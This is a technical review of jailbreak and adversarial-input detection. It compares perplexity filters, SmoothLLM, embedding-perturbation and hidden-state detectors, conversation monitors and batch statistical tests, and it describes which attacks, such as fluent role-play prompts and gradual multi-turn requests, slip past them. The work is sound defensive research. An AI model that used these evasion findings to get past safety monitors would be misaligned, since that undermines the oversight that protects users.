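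A long prompt can hide a strange suffix. If 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 precede a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 1,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 44. A filter can avoid this problem by scoring a few tokens at a time, but it then also flags harmless prompts that contain one odd name or a line of code.

### SmoothLLM

The same suffixes are also fragile, because they depend on their exact characters. SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It has the model answer every copy, checks which answers comply with a jailbreak, and follows the majority. Pratap and colleagues cite results in which changing 10% of the characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%.

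The vote turns a moderate effect into a large one. If the random changes break an attack in 80% of copies, at least half of ten copies will be safe 99.4% of the time, compared with just 3% of the time if the changes break the attack in only 20% of copies. The method needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that a few wrong characters will ruin a jailbreak.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, compared both defences with their own method, which disturbs token embeddings. These are the success rates of four attacks on Vicuna-13B, an open language model, with the model's accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions in the last column:

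| Defence | GCG | Random search | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89% | 69% | 75% | 47% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 88% | 69% | 75% | 46% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 68% | 55% | 52% | 24% |
| Embedding disruption | 1% | 11% | 0% | 26% | 47% |

Both older defences, the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, stopped GCG almost completely. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until the target complies, and AutoDAN-Turbo does something similar with a growing collection of strategies. Their prompts are fluent, and the perplexity filter stopped none of them. It also did little against random search, even though that attack uses a machine-made suffix like GCG's. One possible reason is that the rest of the prompt dilutes the suffix's effect on perplexity. SmoothLLM did slightly better against the fluent attacks, but it halved the model's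 accuracy on harmless instructions because the misspellings it introduces make those harder to follow too.

### Disturbing a prompt until the refusal returns

Lin and colleagues also assume that jailbreaks are fragile, but they add noise to the embeddings of a prompt's tokens instead of changing its characters. Unlike edits to text, this noise can be as small as they like. They then check whether the noise makes the model refuse. A model with safety training would normally refuse the request behind a jailbreak, and an attacker typically revises the prompt until the model first complies. Such a prompt may only barely avoid a refusal, so a small disturbance could bring the refusal back. The log-odds test for images works in much the same way, but it looks for a return to the original class instead of a refusal.

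The detector adds noise to one number in the embedding of the last token or a randomly chosen one. If the noise is too weak, the reply stays the same, and if it is too strong, the model produces nonsense. The strengths that bring back a refusal are scattered among others that have no effect, so the detector has to try many. It flags the prompt if it gets a refusal within a fixed number of attempts.

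On three open models, the method caught 87% to 100% of successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, random search and I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. It caught only 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo. AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts may move the model further from refusing, so that a small disturbance no longer restores the refusal. Adversarial images pushed deep into the wrong class can pass noise tests in the same way.

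The false-positive rate was between 0% and 2%, but both sets of harmless prompts contained only ordinary instructions. A harmless question about poisons or weapons may already be close to triggering a refusal. The search also gives every harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a refusal, 50 attempts would flag 22% of harmless prompts. The measured rates imply a much smaller chance per attempt for ordinary instructions, but they don't show the chance for sensitive questions.

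Harmless prompts also take the most computation to check. The detector can stop as soon as a jailbreak produces a refusal, but it must make every allowed attempt before it passes a harmless prompt. To speed up the search, Lin and colleagues first move a token's embedding towards a few "anchor" embeddings that often restore refusals. They found these anchors using 30 jailbreaks, six from each of the five attacks in their tests. The second stage of the search is random and needs no attack examples, so an operator could run the method without any, but would need more attempts to catch as many jailbreaks.

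For models whose embeddings they couldn't change, Lin and colleagues turned each disturbed embedding into the nearest real words. Using many variants of each prompt, they caught 71% of PAIR's jailbreaks and 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo's on GPT-4.1. They give no false-positive rate for this version, and flagging a prompt when the model refuses any variant is likely to raise it.

Paraphrase offers another stability test. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reduce a prompt to a structured outline and then rewrite the prompt from the outline alone. If important content has disappeared or changed, the prompt is suspicious. This suits attacks that scatter a request across pieces of code or symbols. The success rate of CodeAttack, one such attack, fell from 15.2% to 0.1%, and the rate for a general set of jailbreaks fell from 29.3% to 10.0%.

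The false-positive rate was 2.2% on ordinary requests and 1.6% on harmless requests that sound harmful. These rates are for the whole system, which also asks a language model whether the prompt is unsafe. Yin and colleagues added this second check because role-play jailbreaks often have no unusual structure. The results therefore don't show how well the paraphrase test would work alone, especially on fluent prompts.

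### Hidden states of harmless prompts

The detectors most similar to those for images use a language model's hidden states, the embeddings it computes while producing a reply. Most of them learn from examples of jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare nine such detectors in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and list only three as needing no jailbreak examples.

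Their own detector, MTK, also needs no examples of attacks. It keeps a fixed bank of reference prompts, some harmless and some openly harmful. At each layer of the model, it records how highly the nearest harmless prompts rank among all of a new prompt's neighbours. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours throughout. A jailbreak built around a forbidden request should start near the openly harmful prompts and move towards the harmless ones in later layers, where the model's compliance is determined. Deep k-nearest neighbours looks for a similar change in images.

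An isolation forest then scores the sequence of ranks. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives a high score to any point that ends up alone after only a few splits. Zhang and colleagues train it only on sequences from harmless prompts. On Llama2-7B, an older open model, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts whose wording sounds alarming, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. The average AUROC over ten attacks was 0.94.

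MTK uses no examples of jailbreaks, but its bank includes openly harmful prompts as examples of what the model should refuse. The detector therefore relies on more than a description of ordinary prompts. Developers can easily write these harmful prompts because they don't need to know how anyone will disguise them.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that is fitted using only safe text. It embeds each prompt with three general-purpose text models and does not use the target model. It then checks how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of safe prompts, for example whether the prompt lies about as close to a safe prompt as the safe prompt's own neighbours do. A statistical model fitted on safe prompts turns these measurements into an anomaly score. The safe data was about 40,000 instructions and questions from three public collections.

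On OffensEval, a dataset of offensive language, the detector flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, while the best rival flagged 75.2%. On a hate speech dataset, the detector flagged 3.5% and the best rival 61.7%. But both datasets consist of tweets, while the safe prompts were instructions and questions for a chatbot. Harmless tweets would be a better control, because a detector could do well on this test by recognising tweets, whether or not they were offensive.

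*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) provides direct evidence that detectors can learn to recognise one harmless dataset and treat anything else as an attack. The researchers fitted two simple detectors, one based on nearest neighbours and one on Mahalanobis distance, to 414 harmless examples from one dataset. They then tested the detectors on the remaining fifth of that dataset and on three collections of jailbreaks. The Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect and beat the best published method. When the researchers added harmless inputs from sources the detectors had not seen, the share of flagged inputs that were actually jailbreaks dropped sharply.

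*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) traces the test to JailDAM, an earlier detector that trains an autoencoder on harmless inputs and flags inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. *Revisiting JBShield* also cites a comparison called MAAD, in which the Mahalanobis distance of hidden states was the strongest baseline across seven kinds of failure in language models. Mahalanobis distance is therefore a reasonable first choice, but it still needs to be tested on unfamiliar harmless prompts.

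FrameShield, from *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), tries to make the comparison more specific by separating what a prompt asks for from how it frames the request. It represents the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts with a limited set of directions and, much like the principal-component score for images, scores a new prompt by how much of its framing lies outside them. One version uses the last layer. Another usually detects more, but it uses both harmful and harmless prompts to choose its layer.

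### Hidden states of known attacks

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) learns from both safe and unsafe prompts, but it also looks for anomalies. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the average of each group and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. This could catch a new kind of jailbreak, but it could also flag a harmless question on a new subject.

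Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, train a classifier on labelled jailbreaks. For each layer, they stack the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional table whose dimensions are the prompt, the token's position, and the coordinate of the hidden state. They approximate this table as a sum of 20 simple patterns and describe each prompt by how strongly each pattern appears in it. The classifier uses these strengths to estimate how likely the prompt is to be a jailbreak. Across eight models, it could separate harmless prompts from jailbreaks even in early layers.

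Kadali and Papalexakis then used the classifier to disrupt jailbreaks. For each new prompt, they skipped every layer in which the estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, so that any protection would have to come from their method. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention components, which pass information between tokens, stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 normal replies.

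A broken or incoherent reply to a jailbreak counted as a success, so some of the 78 successes may not have been refusals. The test also provides little evidence about new attacks, because the training and test jailbreaks came originally from the same public collection and neither set included attacks like GCG or PAIR. In most of the 22 failures, the jailbreak used personas or role-play and repeated instructions throughout the prompt.

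### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences against fluent jailbreaks, a kind of prompt that perplexity filters and SmoothLLM were not designed for. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including forums and chat servers, and added some of their own. The prompts use devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The team ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and used another language model to judge whether each reply complied. Three people checked a sample of these judgements.

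Without a defence, four of the six models refused every prompt. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, so the mean success rate was 13.33%. With SmoothLLM it was 15.17%. The other four models are DeepSeek-r1, Gemma 4, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6, and the last two never exceeded 1%. The success rates for the rest were:

| Defence | Gemma | DeepSeek | Phi-4 | Granite | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
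| None | 0% | 0% | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 4% | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 4% | 11% | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 0% | 0% | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 0% | 1.5% | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 1.2% | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

Erase-and-Check removes increasing numbers of tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. Self-denoised smoothing masks 30% of the tokens and asks the model to fill the gaps, while semantic smoothing paraphrases the prompt. Both smoothing methods then take a vote over several copies. Erase-and-Check had the same mean success rate at every erasure depth, including when it removed half the tokens. The harmful meaning runs through the whole text of these prompts, so there is no suffix to remove, and a faithful paraphrase or reconstruction preserves the attack.

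The perplexity filter made no detections in 3,000 records. Those records reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be. If the score depends only on the prompt, finding none in 100 is still compatible with a detection rate of up to about 4%. The filter also used a ratio computed over windows of ten tokens rather than a plain perplexity threshold. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks are no more surprising than harmless text, or even less so, but they show no perplexities for harmless prompts.

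### How much of the difference is chance?

One of the paper's main findings is that Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters disturb the model's refusals without disturbing the attack. The rise is statistically significant by their test (χ² = 4.58, p ≈ 0.03). But Phi-4's rate also fell from 24% to 11% under a perplexity filter that detected nothing. If each rate is based on 100 prompts, the same test gives χ² ≈ 5.9 for the fall, so the evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise.

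A separate rule in the perplexity filter may explain some of the fall in the success rate. The paper reports that this rule filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, even though no score exceeded the threshold. It does not explain how this fits with zero detections. If the paper counted those records as failed attacks, the success rate would be lower.

That can't explain why the attack success rate on Gemma rose from 0% to 5% under the same filter. A filter can only block a prompt or let it through, so it can't make a failed attack succeed. Erase-and-Check, as the paper describes it, can also only block prompts, yet the rate on DeepSeek rose from 0% to 11%. Both increases must have causes other than the defences, such as randomness in the replies, errors by the judge, or small differences in how the tests were run.

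DeepSeek's rate therefore rose by 11 points under a defence that could not have caused the rise. Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM is only slightly larger, and the mean rate under SmoothLLM rose even less, from 80 successful attacks in 600 to 91. SmoothLLM clearly gave little protection in this test, but the audit doesn't establish that it made Phi-4 less safe. Repeating the undefended test several times would show how much the rates vary. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing stands out more clearly, although some runs of that defence ended in errors.

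The audit's single-message tests also leave out harmless prompts, so they can't show how much the defences would hinder ordinary users. The attackers didn't adapt to any defence either, which makes the perplexity filter's failure more serious, because the prompts evaded it without being designed to.

### A monitor for whole conversations

An attacker can also divide a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions. Pratap and colleagues tested this with 6,000 four-turn conversations, and 42.1% ended in a successful jailbreak. DeepSeek, which had refused all 100 single prompts, complied in 75.7% of its conversations.

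They paired these attacks with a monitor that adds up evidence over the conversation:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0.

Here ℓᵢ is positive if turn i looks more like a harmful conversation than a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, four turns that each add 0.5 would trigger the alarm. If every turn looks slightly more harmless than harmful, G stays at zero, even if the conversation as a whole is harmful. The scoring compares harmful with harmless turns, so the monitor isn't unsupervised.

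The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks, or 12.1%. Pratap and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 15.1%, from 523 alarms in the other 3,474 conversations. But those conversations appear to be failed attacks rather than harmless exchanges, and an operator might well want to flag them. The alarms therefore had little to do with whether an attack succeeded, and neither rate measures how often the monitor would interrupt an ordinary user.

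The original developers of this kind of monitor reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues had to choose their own rule for adding up the evidence, and they used a simple keyword scorer for half of their conversations. Their result is a reason for concern about quiet, gradual attacks, but it is weaker evidence about conversation monitors in general.

### Is a fluent jailbreak an anomaly?

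Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are unusual by definition, because they must deviate from natural language to work. This fits GCG's suffixes but not a role-play prompt written by hand, which is natural language. Pratap and colleagues take the opposite view, but their argument also rests partly on a definition, since they call a jailbreak "semantic" only if its perplexity is in the ordinary range. The results for PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are better evidence for this view, because Lin and colleagues didn't choose those attacks for their fluency, yet a perplexity filter stopped none of them on Vicuna-13B.

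A fluent jailbreak is probably not anomalous as text. It may be long, dramatic or oddly insistent, but so are many harmless prompts. A novelist who asks for a villain's speech uses much the same framing as a role-play jailbreak, and a detector fitted on short factual questions could score both as equally anomalous. The alarming but harmless prompts in the MTK tests don't show whether a detector can tell the two apart, because a plain question about a bomb-shaped cake shares an attack's vocabulary but not its framing. A more demanding test would pair each jailbreak with a harmless request in the same role-play.

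There is more reason to expect jailbreaks and ordinary role-play to differ inside the model, because a jailbreak gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse and ordinary role-play doesn't. MTK tests for this by comparing prompts with openly harmful requests, while Lin and colleagues test for it by trying to restore the refusal. Neither method needs examples of jailbreaks, but both need information about what the model should refuse, either from examples of such requests or from the model's own safety training. A description of ordinary prompts alone doesn't provide that information.

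## Is an attack easier to see in a group of inputs than in one?

A shift in anomaly scores that is too small to notice in one input can be detectable in the average of many. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the average to 0.5. A threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs catches only about 13% of attacks. The average of 50 scores has a standard deviation of only 1/√50, or 0.14, so a threshold that flags 5% of clean groups catches about 97% of groups that consist entirely of attacks.

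A detector can collect recent inputs in a window and use a two-sample test to check whether they come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean inputs. The test needs no examples of attacks, but its result applies only to the window as a whole.

### The permutation test

A two-sample test needs a statistic T(X, Y), a number that grows with the difference between the reference set X and the window Y. It also needs a threshold for T. A permutation test finds the threshold by shuffling:

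1. Compute T for the actual reference set and window.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and deal them into a new reference set and window of the original sizes.
3. Compute T for this shuffled split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the actual one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (1 + b)/(R + 1). Raise an alarm if it is no higher than the chosen level, such as 5%.

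Suppose the reference inputs have scores of 1, 2 and 3, the window inputs have scores of 7, 8 and 9, and T is the window's average minus the reference set's. Then T is 8 − 2 = 6. Of the 20 ways to divide the six inputs into two groups of three, only the actual one gives a T that high, so checking all 20 would give a p-value of 1/20, or 5%.

The test limits false alarms because the inputs in a clean window are interchangeable with those in the reference set. If all the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the actual split is equivalent to a random split, so its T is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 values. With 100 shuffles and a 5% level, the test raises an alarm only if the actual T is among the top five of 101 values, which happens at most 5/101 (4.95%) of the time. This limit holds for any statistic and any distribution of clean inputs.

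The guarantee fails if the inputs are not independent, for example when a window contains 50 photographs of the same street. It also holds only on average over possible reference sets, so an operator who keeps comparing new windows with one unrepresentative set may get more than 5% false alarms.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual statistic for this purpose is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is typically 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ drawn from the clean distribution and y and y′ from the window's,

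MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E denotes an average over random draws. The first two terms measure how similar inputs are to others from their own group, and the last measures how similar they are to inputs from the other group. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel.

Early attempts to detect adversarial examples with MMD failed. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, argued that adversarial and clean data did differ, but the tests had been badly set up. They replaced the simple kernel with one based on a neural network and tuned the test to maximize its chance of detecting a difference. They also used a resampling method that accounts for dependence between adversarial inputs. The resulting test, SAMMD, measures similarity between embeddings from the classifier under attack.

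MMD still has trouble detecting changes in spread. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Song and Chen, 2020) compared two groups of 50 random points with 50 coordinates each. The test detected a shift of 0.21 in the average of every coordinate 91.2% of the time, but it detected a 10% increase in variance only 7.1% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

In their second case, the average squared distance is 100 between two points in the tighter group, 110 between two in the wider group, and 105 between one of each. If every distance equalled its average, the kernel exp(−distance²/105) would give similarities of 0.386, 0.351 and 0.368. The similarity between groups is almost exactly halfway between the other two, so MMD² is only about 0.001. Moving the groups' averages apart instead of changing the spread gives about 0.016. With enough data, MMD would detect the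 change in spread too, but random variation hides it in a small window.

### How USAD works

Zhou and colleagues designed USAD (June 2026) to detect changes in spread and stability. Both of its statistics use embeddings from the classifier's last hidden layer, so the operator needs access to the model's internals.

Variance discrepancy compares how widely the two groups are spread. For a group Z, the spread V(Z) is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the statistic is

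VD = (V(X) − V(Y))².

In the example above, the spreads are 0.614 and 0.649. MMD adds the two within-group similarities, which lets their changes cancel, while VD subtracts one from the other. Squaring the difference makes the test respond to windows that are unusually tight as well as unusually wide.

The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how embeddings respond to noise. USAD makes 200 copies of each input, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each, and computes the covariance matrix of their embeddings,

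Σₓ = (1/199) Σₖ (h(x + ηₖ) − h̄)(h(x + ηₖ) − h̄)ᵀ,

where h̄ is the average embedding of the 200 copies. The matrix records how far the embedding moves and in which directions, so it contains more information than a single drift value. USAD then applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of to the embeddings.

USAD combines the two statistics by putting them in a vector t = (VD, PCD) and computing tᵀS⁻¹t. S is the covariance matrix of the statistics when both groups are clean, so, as in the Mahalanobis distance, a statistic that varies a lot on clean data counts for less. The false-alarm guarantee requires estimating S from clean inputs that are not part of the test. Adding the two standardised statistics instead worked nearly as well, with 75.2% detection compared with 79.7% at a budget of 1/255.

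USAD is an unsupervised detector, and tuning its kernel width on attacks would do little to improve it. Changing the width sixteenfold altered the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

### Windows full of attacks

The main tests used a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm level of 5%. Every input in the window was a PGD image with a budget of 4/255 that had fooled the classifier. These are the shares of such windows that each test detected:

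| | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL (combines two kernels) | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Here, PCD adds nothing to what VD detects alone. On a wider network, however, VD alone caught only 32.1% of PGD windows of 50 inputs, while PCD caught 93.7% and USAD 95.9%. An operator who doesn't know how the next attack will affect the network therefore has a reason to use both VD and PCD.

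Results for weaker attacks are less certain. At a budget of 3/255, PCD alone detected 92.4% of windows in one test and 31.3% in another that used the same classifier, attack and window size. At 2/255, USAD detected 92.5% in one test and 77.9% in the other. On ImageNet, USAD detected 99.4% of PGD windows at 4/255 but only 21.7% at 1/255.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who know the detector. They changed PGD so that it raised the classifier's error while keeping the detector's statistic low, with a separate attack for each statistic:

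| | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD alone | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| VD alone | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| USAD | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The attack could hide the change in spread fairly easily, but hiding the unusual response to noise was harder, and an attack on USAD has to do both. The test was not very demanding, though, because the attack gave the two goals fixed weights and the iterative attacks in the paper took only five steps. Against an adaptive version of Carlini-Wagner that took 200 steps, USAD caught 44.8% of windows of 50 inputs. That attack's average L2 perturbation was 0.072, about a third of the L2 perturbation from changing every pixel value by 1/255, so its small size may explain part of the drop. PFD, a detector that judges inputs one at a time, caught none of the images from the version designed to evade it.

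### Attacks mixed with clean inputs

Outside an experiment, most inputs in a window will usually be clean. In the opening example, 5 attacks among 50 inputs would raise the average score by only 0.05, and the test would flag about 10% of such windows. With a single attack, it would flag about 6%, only slightly above its false-alarm rate.

These are the alarm rates for windows of 50 as the share of clean inputs rises, again for PGD at 4/255:

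| Clean inputs in the window | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8% | 34.4% | 19.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| PCD alone | 99.6% | 35.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.8% | 6.0% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% | 3.8% |

The false-alarm rates in the last column are all close to 5%. When 80% of the inputs were clean, VD alone caught more than twice as many windows as USAD. PCD carries almost no information at that level, so including it mostly adds noise. USAD, the combination that protects best against an adaptive attacker, is therefore worse than VD alone at finding a few ordinary attacks in mostly clean traffic.

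Larger windows make attacks easier to detect, but the benefit grows slowly. The signal shrinks in proportion to the share of attacks, while random variation shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so if the share of attacks halves, detecting them takes about four times as much data. The size of the reference set also matters. With n reference inputs and m inputs in the window, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), which never exceeds n.

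A further experiment with a budget of 8/255 and 100 reference inputs fits this rule. With 10% attacks in a window of 50, the effective sample size is 33, and USAD caught 65.0% of windows. With 5% attacks, matching that rate should take an effective size of about 133, but no window is large enough to reach that with only 100 reference inputs. Even with 1,000 inputs in the window, USAD caught only 39.6% of windows. A reference set of 1,000 and a window of 154 would reach the required size, and clean reference inputs are usually easy to collect. With 2% attacks, USAD never caught more than about 11% of windows.

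*SpecGuard* (2026) describes the same problem for backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the input activates bad behaviour planted in the model. When 5% of queries contained the trigger, a window of 100 gave good detection. When 1% did, detection remained weak even with a window of 200. That window would contain two triggered queries on average, although *SpecGuard* suggests that an expected number of one or more is enough to move the average. The four-times rule, under which halving the share of attacks requires a window four times as large, fits these results better. By that rule, a drop from 5% to 1% would require a window 25 times as large, or 2,500 queries.

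An operator can also increase the share of attack inputs in a window by choosing how to group inputs. An attacker's inputs would make up a larger share of a window of requests from one account than of a window of everyone's requests, unless the attacker uses many accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) groups queries by similarity instead. Attacks such as Square send many versions of one image, using the model's responses to adjust it. The detector looks for sequences of similar queries, then tests whether the model's scores change systematically over each sequence. The researchers set its thresholds using Square attacks, so it depends on examples of attacks. It also can't catch an attacker who prepares the image on another model and sends it once.

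Grouping inputs also doesn't help when the individual inputs contain no evidence of an attack, which may be why the conversation monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested missed most gradual jailbreaks.

### A thousand false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research but burdensome in deployment. If a service receives a million clean requests a day and tests them in windows of 50, it runs 20,000 tests and gets 1,000 false alarms a day.

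Each alarm covers 50 inputs, and the test doesn't identify which of them are adversarial. Checking every flagged window means checking 50,000 clean inputs a day, as many as a single-input detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag. Zhou and colleagues show how to divide each statistic into contributions from individual inputs, so an operator could check the most suspicious ones first. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that ranking, and they did not test how well the ranking finds adversarial inputs.

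A stricter level requires more shuffles. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so even the strictest usable level allows about 198 false alarms a day. Reducing them to one a day requires a level of 1 in 20,000 and at least 19,999 shuffles. That stricter level would also lower the detection rate, and the published results for USAD at the 5% level don't show by how much.

USAD also takes a lot of computation. With 200 noisy copies of each input, it would run the classifier an extra 200 million times a day for this service. VD alone needs no noisy copies, and in a timing test on CIFAR-10 it took 0.016 seconds per window, compared with 0.132 for USAD. An operator could test every window with VD and run the full USAD test only on suspicious traffic, but an adaptive attacker would then only have to evade VD.

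### Harmless changes in the traffic

A new camera, a holiday or a new group of customers can also trigger the test, because each can make a clean window differ from the reference set. The permutation guarantee no longer applies when this happens.

Zhou and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. At the 5% level, PCD flagged 7.77% of clean CIFAR-10.1 windows and VD flagged 9.75%. For the service above, that would mean about 1,550 or 1,950 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. They give no figure for the combination. Because the two collections are meant to match, this shift is mild, and fog or a change of camera could have a much larger effect.

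The shift was still far smaller than the one caused by an attack. With thresholds that flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 windows, PCD and VD each detected more than 99.5% of windows of PGD images at 4/255. An operator could set the threshold using clean windows from many different days, so that it allows for the usual amount of change. This replaces the mathematical guarantee with a measured false-alarm rate, and it works only for changes like those already observed. The attack windows in this test also contained only attacks, and a few attacks among clean inputs may shift a window no more than a harmless change does.

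Larger windows make this problem worse because they help the test detect small harmless differences just as much as they help it detect a small share of attacks. With large enough windows, the test would flag nearly every window from a service whose users have changed slightly since the operator collected the reference set.

Several reference sets might cope better with varied traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide whether a stream of jailbreak prompts comes from a new attack method. Its references are known attack methods rather than clean traffic. The detector, Persist-3, compares a window of the last ten prompts with each known method and raises an alarm only if three checks in a row find no match, so a switch between known methods should not trigger it. An operator could also keep separate references for photographs,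 scans and drawings, and investigate only windows that match none of them.

However, a window that mixes two known sources may match neither, so Persist-3 can raise a false alarm just after a switch. Its decision depends on only the last 12 prompts, so the old source soon stops affecting it. But using so few prompts also lowers detection. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of new attack methods, compared with 64.8% for a test that accumulated evidence over the whole stream.

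## How many harmless inputs are flagged?

Any detector that scores inputs one at a time will flag some harmless ones. An operator can control roughly what share of harmless inputs is flagged by setting the threshold on a calibration set of clean inputs, but this works only while new inputs resemble that set. When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce a hundred false alarms for every true one.

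### Setting the threshold

Suppose an operator has scored 1,000 clean inputs and wants to flag 1% of future ones. Setting the threshold at the 990th smallest score, which ten of the 1,000 exceed, flags slightly too many. A new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among the old ones. Eleven of those ranks lie above the 990th score, so the expected rate is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. Conformal calibration moves the threshold up to the 991st smallest score, which lowers the expected rate to 10/1,001, just under 1%. The correction matters more with fewer inputs. With 100, the uncorrected threshold would be the 99th smallest score, and the expected rate would be 2/101, nearly twice the target.

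Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, express the same rule as a p-value. For n calibration inputs,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags x if p(x) is no higher than the target. The chance of flagging a clean input is then at most the target, however good or bad the score is. A score that ignored its input and returned random numbers would have the same guarantee, and would catch 1% of attacks.

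The guarantee has two conditions. First, the operator must fit the score on data outside the calibration set and then leave it fixed, because a detector usually gives lower scores to inputs it was fitted on. Second, new clean inputs must be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the combined inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but photographs taken this summer may not be exchangeable with a calibration set from last winter.

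Even when both conditions hold, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the false-positive rate across those sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 1% target, it is Beta(10, 991), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets produce a rate above 1%, and about 7% produce one above 1.5%.

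Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this does little to help an operator who collects one expensive, unlucky calibration set and then uses it for years. A stricter threshold reduces that risk. If the operator takes the 995th smallest score instead of the 991st, the rate averages 0.6%, and only about 7% of calibration sets produce a rate above 1%. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that gives protection at every possible threshold at once, with a probability that the operator chooses. Both methods reduce the detection rate somewhat.

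Very low target rates need far more calibration data. A p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the standard deviation of the realised rate is as large as the target. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the target takes about a million inputs. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 inputs for most purposes, but its example has a 10% error rate, where random variation is much smaller relative to the target.

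### One attack in 10,000 requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. In general, the share of true alarms is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of attacks in the traffic, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. With these numbers, half the alarms are true only if f falls to about 0.0095%.

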